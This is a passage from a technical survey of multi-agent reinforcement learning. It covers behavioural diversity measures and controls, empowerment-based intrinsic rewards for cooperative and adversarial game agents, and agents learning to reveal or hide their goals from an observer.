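Two other tasks in the same work show that diversity and performance don't always rise together. In one, two robots of different sizes, joined by a rigid bar, must pass through a large gap and a small one. The robots can't observe their own sizes. They never got through with a shared policy, but with separate policies each learned to take the right gap. SND then declined during training, because the robots needed to differ only while lining up. In the other task, the robots are identical, but the bar carries an off-centre weight. Here a shared policy earned as much as separate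 ones, since each robot could infer from its observations which end it was carrying. The shared policy has an SND of zero by definition, even though the robots behave differently. Separate policies did cope better when Bettini and colleagues added noise to the observations after training.

Computing SND requires comparing every pair of agents, which means 4,950 comparisons for a team of 100. *Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) averages over only the pairs linked in a graph. If the links are random, the result estimates ordinary SND, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs sampled. In a training run with 100 agents, sampling a tenth of the pairs tracked full SND throughout, with about a tenth of the computation. With 500 agents, one measurement took 1.6 seconds instead of 15.5.

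A designer can also fix the graph, for instance by linking only agents that communicate. Graph-SND then measures only the differences between linked agents. If A and B share one policy, C and D share another, and the only links are A–B and C–D, Graph-SND is zero, while ordinary SND is two thirds of the distance between the two policies. Ray regards this as correct when the aim is to measure diversity among agents that interact, but it would mislead a designer who wants to know whether the whole team has split into specialists.

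### When specialists can beat identical agents

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* approaches the question from the reward. Each of N agents divides one unit of effort among M tasks. An inner function T turns the efforts that agents put into a task into a score for that task, and an outer function U turns the task scores into the team's reward:

R = U( T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M) )

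The heterogeneity gain is the best reward when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward when they must all divide it the same way. This constraint applies to what agents do, not to whether they share a network.

Two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks. A task's score is the effort of its best contributor, and the team's score is the lower of the two task scores. If both agents put c into the first task and 1 − c into the second, the tasks score c and 1 − c, so the team scores at most 0.5. If each agent instead puts all its effort into a different task, the team scores 1, which is 0.5 more than the best it can do when both agents split their effort the same way.

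Suppose instead that a task's score is the sum of the agents' efforts. Two agents that each split their effort evenly give both tasks a score of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as two specialists. The gain is zero because only the total effort on each task matters. This depends on agents being able to divide their effort. If each agent must put all its effort into one task, identical agents all choose the same task and leave the other with none, so specialists do better again.

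The next table gives the gain for two agents and two tasks. The first number in each cell is for divisible effort and the second for all-or-nothing effort.

| Team's score | Task scores its worst contributor | Task scores the average effort | Task scores its best contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst task | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 |
| Average task | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Best task | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

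The general result for divisible effort depends on whether a task benefits from concentrating effort in fewer contributors. T is called Schur-convex if shifting effort from a smaller contributor to a larger one, with the total effort on the task fixed, never lowers the score. It is Schur-concave if the same shift never raises the score. Summing the squares of the efforts gives a Schur-convex T, since one full effort scores 1 and two half efforts score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Summing their square roots gives a Schur-concave T, since one full effort still scores 1 but two half efforts score 1.41.

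If T is Schur-concave, the gain is always zero. Replacing each specialist's effort on each task with the team's average effort on it keeps every task's total effort the same and lowers no score, so identical agents can do at least as well. If T is strictly Schur-convex and the team's reward rises with every task score, the gain is positive. Reassigning the work in the best plan for identical agents so that agents concentrate on fewer tasks, while keeping each task's total effort the same, raises the scores and therefore the team's reward.

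The one exception is when the best plan for identical agents already puts everyone's whole effort into a single task. With squared efforts and a team reward that adds up the task scores, two specialists get 1 + 1 = 2, but two agents that both work full-time on the first task also get 2. The outer function matters because it determines whether a team can neglect a task without losing reward. Specialisation helps most when every task needs attention and one full-time agent is enough for each.

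This helps explain EOI's poor results in joint foraging, since two agents that must stand at the same food gain nothing by splitting up. But it doesn't explain EOI's poor results at covering landmarks, where the theory favours specialists if one agent is enough for each landmark.

### Testing the theory with learning agents

The theory assumes the best possible plans, which agents may not find. The experiments measure the gain as the return of a team with separate networks minus the return of a team with a shared network. In the two-agent game with divisible effort, the gain after training was 0.504 for the best-contributor, worst-task case, and all nine combinations came within 0.005 of the prediction. With four agents and four tasks, the two positive gains were 0.69 and 0.72, slightly below the predicted 0.75.

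The predictions also held up fairly well when agents had to move. In one task, two agents steer towards two goals, and effort is measured by closeness to a goal. The gain was 0.21 when the team's score was set by its worst task and each task's score by its best contributor. Agents with a shared network went to the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks took one goal each. Where the theory predicted no advantage for specialists, separate networks sometimes did slightly worse because they took longer to learn the same behaviour. In a game of tag with two chasers and two evaders, the two largest gains were 3.47 and 1.68, both where the theory predicts an advantage. A third predicted advantage came out at 0.36 with a standard deviation of 1.44 across nine seeds, too noisy to count as confirmation.

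A football drill tested a reward that only partly fits the theory. It combined the usual football reward with a term for how two agents divided their attention between the ball and a defender. The gain was 1.76 when that term favoured specialists, with one agent attending to each, and close to zero when it didn't.

Letting agents observe more can remove the advantage of separate networks. In the task with two goals, this advantage shrank as agents with a shared network could sense each other from farther away, because they could then coordinate to take different goals. Dividing the work still helped, but it no longer required different policies.

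A search algorithm called HetGPS finds environments where agents gain from behaving differently. It trains one team whose agents share a network and another whose agents have separate networks, and adjusts the environment's parameters by gradient ascent to increase the second team's advantage in return. In this experiment, the parameters controlled the shapes of the inner and outer functions. Starting from plain averages, the search moved the inner function towards counting only the best contributor and the outer function towards counting only the worst task, as the theory predicts. It reached the same region from a deliberately bad starting point. Running the search in the opposite direction would find environments where a shared policy is enough.

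So far the search has varied only the reward. The theory likewise assumes agents of equal ability and does not establish when the environment's dynamics make differences between agents useful. Physical constraints make them useful in the example of the two robots facing gaps of different sizes.

### Fixing the amount of difference

A diversity bonus changes what agents are trying to maximise, and the designer can't tell in advance how much diversity a given weight will produce. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave the reward alone and build the desired amount into the policies. Their method, Diversity Control (DiCo), gives each agent a policy with a shared part and a part of its own:

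πᵢ(o) = shared(o) + (target / D) × ownᵢ(o)

The sum applies to the parameters of the action distribution, such as its mean. D is the SND of the agents' own parts before scaling. Suppose that at some observation the shared part is 0.2 and the two agents' own parts are 0.5 and −0.1, so D is 0.6. With a target of 1.2, the scaling factor is 2 and the agents' means become 1.2 and 0, which puts them the target distance apart. This works because the shared part cancels when two agents are compared, and scaling their own parts multiplies every distance by the same factor. In practice D is a running estimate from recent batches, so the match is close but not exact.

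DiCo fixes the total amount of difference between agents at a target, and the task reward determines where they differ. Because difference itself is not rewarded, agents earn nothing by idling in separate corners. In a navigation task with two goals, agents learned to differ in the area between the goals, where they had to go opposite ways, and to act alike where both goals lay in the same direction. With a target of zero, they stopped halfway between the goals.

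The most informative test was a game of tag in which two chasers shared a reward for touching an evader. Chasers with separate, unconstrained policies reached an SND of about 0.3 and ran after the evader together. DiCo with a target of 0.3 earned the same reward, so the architecture alone gave no advantage. Doubling the target to 0.6 almost doubled the reward, and the chasers learned to mark the evader, close in from two sides and spread out to cut it off. Unconstrained training had therefore settled on too little diversity. However, the evader stopped learning after three million frames, and one that kept learning might have learned to counter these tactics.

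More diversity isn't always better. In a task where agents push a package together, Bettini and colleagues improved training by setting the diversity target below the level that unconstrained agents reached. When all the agents had the same goal, a high target forced them to reach it in different ways, but they didn't divide the work.

Agents can also meet the target with differences that have no effect. If a simulator caps force at 1, policies that call for forces of 2 and 5 count as different but push equally hard. Bettini and colleagues describe a way to discourage this particular case. They name the choice of target as the method's main limitation, since it takes some knowledge of the task. One remedy is to set only a minimum or a maximum and rescale the policies only when they fall outside that limit. The computation needed to measure D is also a problem for large teams, and Graph-SND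 reduces it. With 50 agents, Ray's controller used a tenth of the pairs and stayed within 1% of its targets, and average rewards were indistinguishable from those under full SND.

### Searching for the right amount

Patel and Jerath (2026), in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, adjust DiCo's target during training. Their method, Adaptive Diversity Control (ADiCo), borrows a technique from control engineering:

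1. Add a small wave to the current target, so that it is sometimes a little higher and sometimes a little lower.
2. Train the team at that target for one cycle, then measure its average return over 200 episodes.
3. Check whether returns tend to rise when the target is higher or when it is lower.
4. Move the target in the better direction and repeat.

They tested ADiCo with three agents and five seeds on six versions of two tasks. In navigation, the team settled at an SND of 1.2 to 1.3 with three goals, about 0.8 with two goals, and almost zero with one. The two-goal value is close to what the task implies. Two of the agents share a goal, so only two of the three pairs need to differ, and SND should be about two thirds of its value with three goals, or 0.8 to 0.87. In the other task, balancing a ball on a platform, ADiCo kept diversity low. Unconstrained agents became more diverse during training,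 and their performance collapsed with the heaviest ball.

ADiCo earned rewards comparable to DiCo's with the best of nine fixed diversity targets. Finding that target took nine full training runs for each version of the task, while ADiCo needed one. With three goals, ADiCo reached the same range of diversity whether its target started at 0, 0.5 or 1.

The method can wrongly attribute changes in returns to diversity when they come from the agents' learning. Patel and Jerath expect this problem to be worse with opponents that adapt. The search may also stop at a local optimum. Because the whole team shares a single target, the method can't give some roles more freedom than others.

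### Changing roles during a task

DiCo ties each deviation from the shared policy to a particular agent, which is awkward when an agent has to change jobs partway through, as the second StarCraft decoy does. In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026) let events trigger such changes. An event is a change in the situation that calls for different behaviour, such as a door opening, a teammate disappearing or a sensor detecting something new.

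When an event occurs, a hypernetwork (a network that outputs weights for another network) takes the event and all the agents' observations as input. It gives each agent a small adjustment to the last layer of the shared policy, and the agent keeps this adjustment until the next event. The method controls diversity as DiCo does, but measures it across all the behaviours in use in a batch of simulations, regardless of which agent performs them.

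The clearest test is the Pressure Plate task. One agent must stand on a plate to hold a door open while its teammates go through, and a teammate must then hold down a second plate on the far side so that the first agent can follow. Only the event-based method solved it. When Büchi and colleagues let the hypernetwork assign behaviours only once, at the start, the last agent remained stuck behind the door. Nothing else had changed, so this is good evidence that reassignment mattered. A rival method that generated new policy weights at every step also failed and was the least stable in training, so frequent change is not enough by itself.

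On four established tasks, with five seeds each, the event-based team completed at least 95% of episodes. On one of them, where agents spread out to reach several targets, DiCo completed about 80%. In football, every other method finished close to zero. These comparisons somewhat favour the new method, because its hypernetwork needs every agent's observations whenever an event occurs, even after training, whereas a DiCo agent acts on its own. Designers also have to define the events by hand, which can mean telling the team when its roles should change.

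### Specialisation without a diversity reward

Agents may also specialise because they compete or because they are pursuing a shared goal. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) give a team only a description of the desired outcome. In a StarCraft-like battle, the goal is for the enemies' total health to be zero. The agents get no reward for diversity, influence or novelty, and they all share one network.

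The agents learn from whatever outcomes they reach. A network learns to place each observation and action close to the outcomes that tend to follow, so distance in its internal representation reflects how likely an outcome is. Each agent then chooses actions that bring the team closer to the goal by this measure. A team that has never won can still learn that certain actions lead to lower enemy health.

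On one of five battle maps, this method won about three times as often as MAPPO, a standard algorithm with a centralised critic, which was rewarded only for winning. On the other four, this method was the only one of the three tested to win at all. On a map with two types of unit, Nimonkar and colleagues found that the units first ran away, then learned to stand and shoot. By eight million steps they had begun to specialise, with stalkers attacking from a distance and zealots fighting at close range.

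This is evidence that a team can divide its work without a reward for doing so, but it is weaker than the evidence on winning. Nimonkar and colleagues describe the specialisation from recordings of play, and the two types of unit have different weapons, which already favours giving them different roles. The evidence would be stronger if identical units had come to divide the work.

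## Rewarding control over the future when several agents act

The influence reward is zero for an agent whose behaviour never varies. Empowerment avoids this drawback because it measures how much an agent could change its own future, whether or not the agent ever does so.

### Potential control and actual control

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted one quantity that could replace goals designed separately for each task. They took the idea partly from Othello, where a player with more available moves is usually better off. Counting moves is too crude in general, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several. They therefore treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends in a sequence of n actions, and the output is the reading of its own sensor n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

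E = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

The maximum is over every possible probability distribution over action sequences. E is zero if nothing the agent does affects what it senses.

The distribution that achieves the maximum is used only to measure empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that the agent calculates how it could affect the world without actually doing so. An agent rewarded for empowerment moves to places where it has many options, and may behave quite predictably there.

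Effective empowerment is the same mutual information without the maximum, computed for the policies that the agents actually follow. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) introduced the term because a learning algorithm has samples of current behaviour but not of the behaviour that would achieve the maximum. An agent that always walks north in an open field has high empowerment but zero effective empowerment. The influence reward also depends on the policies in use, but it measures the effect on another agent's action instead of on the agent's own future.

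The mutual information between actions and resulting states can be far below the capacity, even for an agent that chooses every action equally often. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks actions uniformly at random, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. The capacity is 1 bit, which the agent can reach by choosing the unusual action half the time.

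### A partner in the way

Put an agent on a grid where it can move north, south, east or west, and let its sensor report its position. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), empowerment without noise is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. The usual convention, as *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes it, is that a move into an obstacle leaves the agent where it is. Now let a partner block some of the neighbouring cells. Looking one step ahead, the agent has:

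| Cells blocked | Possible positions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 1 | 0 bits |

Blocking one neighbouring cell doesn't reduce the agent's one-step empowerment, because staying put replaces the lost position. Over two steps, blocking a cell increases empowerment. On an open grid the agent can finish in nine different cells (3.17 bits), but with one neighbouring cell blocked it can finish in eleven (3.46 bits). Bumping into the obstacle uses up a move, so the agent can finish next to where it started, which is impossible with two unobstructed moves. A partner rewarded for this agent's two-step empowerment would therefore have a reason to stand in its way. Adding a "wait" action removes this anomaly. Two-step empowerment is then 3.70 bits on the open grid and still 3.46 bits with one cell blocked, and blocking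 a cell also reduces one-step empowerment.

A partner can also reduce an agent's control by being unpredictable. Suppose two agents push the same cart, each by one unit to the left or right. If the partner always pushes right, the agent's own push decides between two final positions, and its empowerment is 1 bit. If the partner tosses a coin, the cart ends up where it started half the time, whichever way the agent pushed, and empowerment falls to 0.5 bits. Each agent's actions add noise to the effects of the other's actions. But if the agent's sensor also detects the partner's push, the agent can account for it, and empowerment returns to 1 bit.

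Klyubin and colleagues' agent commits to its whole action sequence in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far. It measures a human's control in the presence of a robot and averages the robot's action out of the channel.

### An equilibrium of empowered agents

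Shah, Polani and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, compute empowerment for many agents at once. They model the group as an interference channel, a standard object in communication theory in which several senders each have their own receiver but disturb one another's signals. Here an agent's signal is its action sequence and its receiver is its own future state. The calculation has five steps:

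1. Work out how the group would move if nobody acted, and how sensitive each agent's future is to small actions by itself and by every other agent.
2. Give each agent a limited "power" budget, which caps how much its hypothetical actions can vary.
3. For one agent, treat the others' hypothetical actions as noise and find the distribution of its own actions that carries the most information. The solution, called water-filling, spends the budget where the signal is strongest relative to the noise.
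4. Do the same for the next agent, and keep going round until no distribution changes.
5. Each agent then takes a real action that increases either its own empowerment (the egoistic policy) or that of a chosen other agent (the altruistic policy).

When each agent's action and reading is a single number, empowerment for two agents reduces to

E = ½ ln [ 1 + g²P / (σ² + h²P′) ]

where g and h are the effects of the agent's own actions and its partner's on the agent's future, P and P′ are their budgets, and σ² is the sensor noise. With g, P and P′ at 1 and σ² at 0.1, an agent that its partner can't affect has an empowerment of 1.20 nats. If the partner's actions affect it half as strongly as its own do, the value is 0.67.

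When step 4 settles, the hypothetical actions used for measurement are in equilibrium. But in step 5 each agent chooses its real action assuming the others do nothing, so the group's actual behaviour need not be an equilibrium.

Shah and colleagues first tried two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent can turn only its own hinge and sense only its own angle. A pendulum balanced upright offers a lot of control, since a small push decides which way it falls. When one egoistic agent was much stronger than the other, it usually swung upright and stayed there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent has. Without being told to do either, the agents competed or cooperated depending on their relative strength.

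In a second version, the left agent remained egoistic while the right agent worked to increase the left agent's empowerment. The left agent then got upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not have done so alone, and it needed less strength when the right agent was stronger.

The other experiment used a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed. By default, each agent turned towards the average heading of its neighbours, and the flock soon flew in one direction. Shah and colleagues also let each agent control its turning and gave it a sensor for its own heading. Under the default rule alone, average empowerment fell as the flock aligned, because neighbours pulled every agent back into alignment. Egoistic agents kept their empowerment much higher by splitting into two streams that flowed in opposite directions. The flock's order parameter, which is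 1 when all agents share a heading and 0 when their headings cancel out, stayed near 0.

In a flock of 100, one leader tried to increase its own empowerment, while the other 99 tried to increase the leader's. The 99 lined up with each other, and the leader moved against them. The leader's empowerment rose, but the others gave up their freedom of direction to make this possible.

These agents know the equations of motion and recalculate everything at each step, rather than learning by trial and error. They have no task reward. The results still show designers that an egoistic agent gains by holding down a weaker partner that disturbs it. A learner with the same reward would have the same incentive, but it might not discover how to act on it. It would have to estimate both how its surroundings behave and the maximum in the definition while its partners' policies kept changing. The calculation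 also assumes that small actions have roughly proportional effects, which poorly describes a door that is either open or shut. Shah and colleagues leave training with this objective, and combining it with a task reward, to future work.

One part of the method may scale well, because a learner could probably ignore all agents but its neighbours. In the flock, an agent affected others in the nearest distance band about 700 times as strongly as those in the next band.

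### Why another flock stays together

Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, gave agents a closely related aim and got the opposite result. Under their rule, future state maximisation, an agent tries to keep as many different views of the world as possible available to it. Each agent is a disc with a ring of 40 light sensors, and a sensor reads 1 if other discs fill more than half of its field and 0 otherwise. At every step the agent can keep its speed, slow down, speed up, or turn 15 degrees left or right. For each of these five moves, it looks four steps ahead, assuming that the other agents keep moving in straight lines, and counts the distinct views it could have during those steps. It stops counting along any path at the point where it would hit another agent. It then makes the move with the highest count.

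Fifty such agents formed a tight flock with an order parameter of about 0.98, within 1% of a typical value for starlings. Collisions were between a hundred and a thousand times rarer than in a control. The agents all fly the same way because the rule counts variety in the future, not in the present. Agents flying side by side can easily change their relative positions, which changes what they see. An agent that leaves the flock soon has almost nothing to look at, so its possible futures all look alike.

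The flock is stable only under suitable conditions. With a horizon shorter than four steps, agents left the flock more and more often, and groups that started out scattered or facing different ways broke into smaller flocks. The number of sensors also matters, because with too few, different situations look the same, and with too many, every view is unique and the count no longer favours any move.

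Much of the contrast with the two opposing streams comes from what the agents sense. Charlesworth and Turner's agents sense their neighbours, so having others nearby gives them more possible sensor readings. Shah and colleagues' agents sense only their own heading, so they lose control when neighbours pull it into line. Klyubin and colleagues make the same point with an animal living in total darkness, whose eyes add to its empowerment only if it can also produce a flash that they can see. The comparison between the flocks isn't a clean test, though, because only one model has a built-in pull towards alignment and the two make different assumptions about what the other agents will do. A later model from the same line of work, in *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), produced aligned groups, disordered groups and rotating clusters from a single principle.

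Charlesworth and Turner also trained a neural network to copy their rule, using 10 million recorded decisions. Its flocks closely resembled the originals, but it needed the previous view as well as the current one. So a network can produce this kind of behaviour with little computation once it has learned from examples. This network didn't have to discover the behaviour itself, as a reinforcement learner would.

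### Companions that protect and follow

A designer can also reward one agent for another's control. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, did this for a computer-controlled companion in a small dungeon game. The companion picks the action that maximises

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment

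averaged over what the player might do next. Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player senses later. All three quantities look two actions ahead. (Reversing the aim, so that a character minimises the player's empowerment, produces an enemy.)

A dead player has no empowerment, so the first term makes the companion shoot an enemy that is about to kill the player, even if the enemy is no danger to the companion. The term for the companion's own empowerment keeps it alive, but also makes it prefer the middle of a room to a narrow corridor where it could move in only two directions. The transfer term counteracts this preference, because the companion can't affect the player once they are separated. When this term's weight was at least 0.3, the companion followed the player through the corridor. It also tended to stand diagonally from the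 player, close enough to help without blocking the way.

The plain formula failed in two ways. The companion protected the player only when its lookahead exceeded the player's remaining health, because a wounded game character can do everything a healthy one can until it dies. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made the companion calculate as though a character's actions fail more often as its health falls, so that injury immediately reduces the character's calculated control over the future. The companion also sometimes fled from the player, because it treated being shot by its ally as no less likely than anything else the ally might do. The researchers fixed this by having the companion disregard player actions that would probably kill it.

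When enemies threatened both characters and the player would be hurt but not killed, the companion first escaped and then killed the player's attacker. When the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself. This matches the priorities that Guckelsberger and colleagues had set, but the evidence comes from a handful of scenes built to test particular duties. They found the weights by experiment and added fixes when a scene went wrong. They didn't test whether people enjoyed playing with the companion. Like the pendulums and flocks, the companion plans from known rules and doesn't learn.

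### Empowerment as a reward for learning teams

van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, added empowerment to the shared task reward of agents that do learn. Their concern was that agents trained together come to rely on what a partner usually does and stop reacting to what it is actually doing. They tried two rewards:

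transfer empowerment = max I(aₖ ; aⱼ′ | s)

joint empowerment = max I(a ; s′ | s)

The first is the greatest effect that agent k's action could have on agent j's next action. Training raises it by making agent j more responsive. The second is the effect that the whole team's joint action a could have on the next state s′. It takes less computation for large teams because it doesn't need a calculation for every pair of agents. Because it measures the team as a whole, it can rise while an individual member loses control.

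Transfer empowerment closely resembles the influence reward, but differs in that it takes a maximum over agent k's behaviour. Its value therefore stays high even if agent k settles on a single best action, provided that agent j would have responded differently to another action. This lets an agent with a fixed role keep the full reward.

In one test, three agents had to reach three different landmarks without colliding:

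| Agents | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG alone | 80.5% | 53.3% |
| Influence reward | 61.9% | 70.3% |
| Transfer empowerment | 89.9% | 43.3% |
| Joint empowerment | 95.9% | 13.3% |

van der Heiden and colleagues explain the drop in collisions by the fact that agents close together have little room to manoeuvre, so joint empowerment is low there. In a simulation with three cars, joint empowerment cut collisions at junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%, and on a road with obstacles from 31.9% to 12.4%.

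In another task, a speaker guided a listener to one of several landmarks. With three landmarks and three symbols, transfer empowerment made no real difference. The listener arrived in 91.1% of episodes, compared with 92.0% under MADDPG. With six landmarks, only five symbols, and obstacles that only the speaker could see, the listener arrived in 61.1% of episodes with transfer empowerment, 40.5% under MADDPG, and 31.5% with the influence reward. Transfer empowerment helped when the listener had to keep following directions and couldn't simply learn one destination per symbol.

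These gains are large, but the results include no measure of variation between training runs. The influence reward's poor performance is also hard to interpret, because the reward did no such harm in Yu and colleagues' navigation task and its effect is sensitive to its weight. More importantly, van der Heiden and colleagues leave cooperation with unfamiliar partners to future work. Their agents did better with the partners they had trained with, so the experiments support the claim about coordination more directly than the claim about robustness.

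### Helping without knowing the goal

A helper that keeps another agent's options open doesn't need to know that agent's goals. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers this way, using three measures of how much choice the other agent, the leader, has. Discrete choice is the logarithm of the number of states the leader can reach in n steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state n steps from now. Immediate choice, the easiest to estimate, is the entropy of the leader's next action.

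Empowerment subtracts H(S|A), the uncertainty that the leader's actions don't explain, from H(S), while entropic choice is H(S) alone. If the wind blows a leader about at random, the leader has high entropic choice but no empowerment. A helper rewarded for the leader's entropic choice could therefore, in principle, earn its reward by exposing the leader to the wind.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their helpers in grids with doors and dead ends, in a foraging game and in a game of tag. The helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. But in the grids, a helper could also end up blocking the leader. It is easy to see why a dead end might cause this. Say that the leader can reach 20 cells from an open room but only three from inside a narrow passage, at the horizon the helper uses. Its discrete choice is 4.3 bits in the room and 1.6 in the passage,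 so the helper gains by standing in the entrance, even if what the leader wants is at the far end. A longer horizon reduces the penalty for entering, since it counts the cells that the leader could reach after coming back out. (The options of any third agent count for nothing in this reward, whatever the horizon.)

Myers and colleagues prove that if the human acts roughly rationally, can eventually reach every state, and is equally likely to have any of a very broad range of goals, then high effective empowerment over a long enough horizon guarantees a certain level of average reward across those goals. The guarantee doesn't cover a particular person who wants the thing in the dead end. Effective empowerment reduces this problem somewhat, because it favours futures that the person's current behaviour already leads to, and a person who keeps heading for the passage shows some interest in it.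 Earlier helpers used cruder estimates. The full calculation was too slow for work with people, so *AvE* (2020), for instance, measured how widely a person's final states would vary if they acted at random. Myers and colleagues' learned estimate did better than earlier methods in simple grids and also worked in Overcooked.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies effective empowerment to an assistant that suggests text. The assistant should write the parts where the human's choice would make little difference to what follows, and leave the rest to the human. If the human's next piece of text has low entropy under another model, meaning that it is highly predictable, the human gives up little control by letting the assistant write it. Unpredictable text isn't necessarily important, since the human may only be choosing between two synonyms. The assistant will therefore leave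 some unimportant choices to the human, which is safer than making important ones for them, as long as the model's predictions are accurate.

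## Rewarding rivalry and concealment

Most rewards built on mutual information can produce competition as well as cooperation if the designer reverses a sign or changes whose control is rewarded. An agent rewarded for making its goal easy to infer will hide the goal if the designer subtracts that quantity from the reward instead of adding it. When one of two linked pendulums maximised only its own control, it held the other down.

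In some games, agents compete even without an intrinsic reward. In a zero-sum game, for example, whatever one side gains the other loses. A simple way to tell where the rivalry comes from is to remove the intrinsic reward and check whether the agents' interests still conflict.

There is far less evidence on rivalry than on teams. Son and colleagues describe intrinsic rewards as widely used in cooperative learning, and an independent benchmark has tested identity rewards on 21 tasks. By contrast, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* calls the behaviour of empowerment among interacting agents "largely unexplored". Most results on rivalry come from single studies, often in small environments the researchers built to demonstrate their own reward.

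### Lowering an opponent's control

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, turned the dungeon companion into an adversary. The player has to reach a goal tile, and the adversary picks the action that maximises

0.5 × adversary's empowerment − 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.1 × transfer empowerment

All three quantities are calculated over the next three actions. Transfer empowerment, the adversary's possible effect on what the player senses, keeps its plus sign because a character must be able to reach the player either to harm or to help them. This term therefore keeps the adversary near the player even when the adversary can't yet do any damage.

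In this sense, the adversary is near the player when it can affect the player. In one scene, floor triggers in the adversary's room fired turrets at the player's corridor, and transfer empowerment was highest on and around the triggers whose turrets could hit the player. The adversary stepped on those triggers as the player walked past their turrets, and waited between triggers when the player was between turrets. Once the player came close, the adversary left the triggers to attack directly, but if it had only one health point left, it stayed put and shot from a distance.

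The term for the adversary's own empowerment makes it cautious. In an arena divided by a wall with narrow gaps, an adversary with a ranged attack stayed in its own half and shot the player only if the player came in. For example, if entering a gap lowered the adversary's empowerment by 1.5 bits and the player's by 1 bit, the weights above would give the adversary a loss of 0.75 and a gain of 0.5, ignoring transfer empowerment, so it would stay. With weights of 0.1 and −1, it would lose 0.15 and gain 1, so it would enter. When Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the weights in this direction, the adversary chased the player through the arena.

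The adversary harms the player mostly because its objective subtracts the player's empowerment. On a platform surrounded by lava, the adversary stood in the player's way. Once it could push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back. When Guckelsberger and colleagues also let it heal the player, the adversary still pushed the player in, but healed it just enough to keep it alive and too weak to return to the platform. A dead player has no empowerment, but the adversary can no longer control it. With less weight on its own empowerment, the adversary let the player die.

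Minimising an opponent's control is therefore a different aim from beating the opponent, and the formula doesn't include the goal tile. Guckelsberger and colleagues only describe what the adversary did in a few chosen scenes, without reporting win rates or tests with players. The adversary's calculation uses the known rules of the game and treats the player's actions as random, so a player on the platform is considered as likely to walk into the lava as away from it. These results don't show that a learning agent would discover the same tactics.

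### Revealing or hiding a goal

An agent can also compete by giving less away. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice knows which of several goals pays off, and Bob has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone, without a model of Bob, to maximise

task reward + β × I(A; G | S)

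where A is her action, G her goal and S her state. A positive β rewards her for revealing the goal and a negative β for hiding it. At each step the information term is the divergence D(π_g ‖ π₀) between her policy for the current goal and the average of her policies over all goals. This is the influence reward's formula with Alice's goal in place of another agent's action.

Suppose there are two equally likely goals, one to the left and one to the right. On the direct path, Alice turns towards her goal at the first fork. Her average policy there is half left and half right, so her turn reveals log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. She could instead enter a corridor that leads towards both goals. That move is the same for either goal, so it reveals nothing, but the detour reduces her task reward by 0.2. Counting only this fork, she hides her goal once the penalty exceeds 0.2 per bit.

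The corridor has to split eventually, and her move there reveals her goal. But π₀ gives both goals equal weight even after her earlier moves have revealed it, so the formula penalises her again at every step where the other goal would call for a different move. If the direct path has three more such steps and the corridor splits only at its last step, the formula counts 4 bits for the direct path and 1 for the corridor. She then hides her goal once the penalty exceeds 0.2/3, or about 0.07 per bit.

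In Strouse and colleagues' first test, the goals were the two top corners of a five-by-five grid. Alice could hide her goal without losing any reward, because she could go straight up first and turn only when she had to. When she was rewarded for sharing her goal, she went left or right at once. The researchers then froze her policy and trained Bob to reach the goal while watching her. Bob took about 30% longer when Alice hid her goal than when she shared it, and Alice beat him to the goal more often by a similar margin. Without the added reward, the results fell in between but closer to sharing. These figures use the best of ten Bobs for each of five Alices in each condition, a sensible way to test concealment because a poor observer is easy to fool.

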